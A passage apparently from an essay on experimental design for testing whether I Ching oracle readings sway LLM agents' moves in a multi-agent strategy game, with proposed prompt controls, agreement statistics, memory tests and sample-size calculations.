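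Han's memory would be easier to clean. Chan's software ranks stored lessons by relevance (a weight of 0.5), recency (0.3) and confidence (0.2). Relevance depends on situational features such as territory and threat level, so a lesson about "Clinging Fire" can return whenever the board looks similar, even if Han has just drawn a different hexagram. The software could store what Han did and what happened but leave out the hexagram, which wouldn't be useful in the next game.

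A developer can also limit the damage without detecting when an agent is distracted. Before an irreversible step, the software could ask a fresh copy of the agent to make the same decision without the optional text, and consult the user if the two disagree. This at least doubles the computation for those steps, and sampling noise will cause some false alarms. The check also works only for text the agent doesn't need.

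### A test for drawn text

Chan's memory-free test is a good starting point, but its prompts differed in length and directness, and it left out the scrambled text. A better version would use six prompts, all with the same strategic questions or none:

| Prompt | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | More runs of the same prompt | Sampling noise |
| A neutral passage, with an instruction to interpret it | No added text | Extra length and the task of interpreting |
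| A fully scrambled reading, with the instruction | Neutral passage | Incoherent text |
| A real reading, with the instruction | Scrambled reading | Coherent meaning |
| A real reading, without the instruction | Real reading with it | The instruction to interpret |
| A real reading with a posture label, and the instruction | Real reading without the label | Direct advice |

The passages should be the same length in tokens, and every instruction should require the same amount of writing. The neutral passage could describe how people make paper. Scrambling has to cover the hexagram's number, its name and the individual Chinese characters. As a check, the experimenter could ask another model to identify the hexagram from the scrambled text. If it does better than chance, some of the meaning has survived.

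Each board needs many different readings, with at least two runs per reading. Two runs with the same reading should agree more often than two runs with different readings if the content matters. The size of that gap has a simple meaning:

$$P(\text{agree} \mid \text{same reading}) - P(\text{agree} \mid \text{different readings}) = \sum_a \operatorname{Var}_t\big[P(a \mid s, t)\big]$$

The right side adds up, over all actions *a*, how much the action's probability on board *s* varies between readings *t*. If half of the readings make Han hold 70% of the time and the other half 30%, two runs agree 58% of the time when they share a reading and 50% of the time when their readings are drawn independently. Researchers can make this comparison without deciding beforehand whether "Conflict" means waiting or cooperating.

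With 40 boards, 50 readings per board and two runs per reading, each prompt takes 4,000 calls. The six prompts take 24,000 calls per model. That is 25 times as many as Chan made, but far fewer than the 202,290 runs in Lia and Dipta's study. If a prompt's effect varies between boards with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this design has an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 5.4 points in the hold rate. Using 100 boards with 20 readings each would lower the detectable change to about 4.2 points for the same number of calls.

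The experimenter should repeat the test on several models, since equally capable agents can differ as much as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 do. Before seeing the results, the experimenter should choose the agents' orders as the main measure. Explanations and messages are worth recording separately, but they can look the same when the actions differ. In each of Chan's conditions, 76% to 91% of Han's diplomatic messages proposed peace or an alliance, with no detectable difference between prompts.

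The effect of memory should be tested separately. The experimenter could save all seven agents' memory banks after the fifth game of a campaign and play the sixth game many times from that copy, half the time with an oracle. Chan's software always retrieves the same lessons for the same memory and board, so every run would start from the same history. Repeating this with memory banks from several campaigns would show whether the oracle's effect depends on what the agents have already learned.

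Testing whether an oracle changes the course of a whole campaign requires several independent campaigns with each prompt. Suppose the share of games in which Chu invades Qin varies between campaigns with a standard deviation of 20 points. Eight campaigns per prompt would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 30 points, and 20 campaigns per prompt would give the same chance of detecting a difference of about 18 points.
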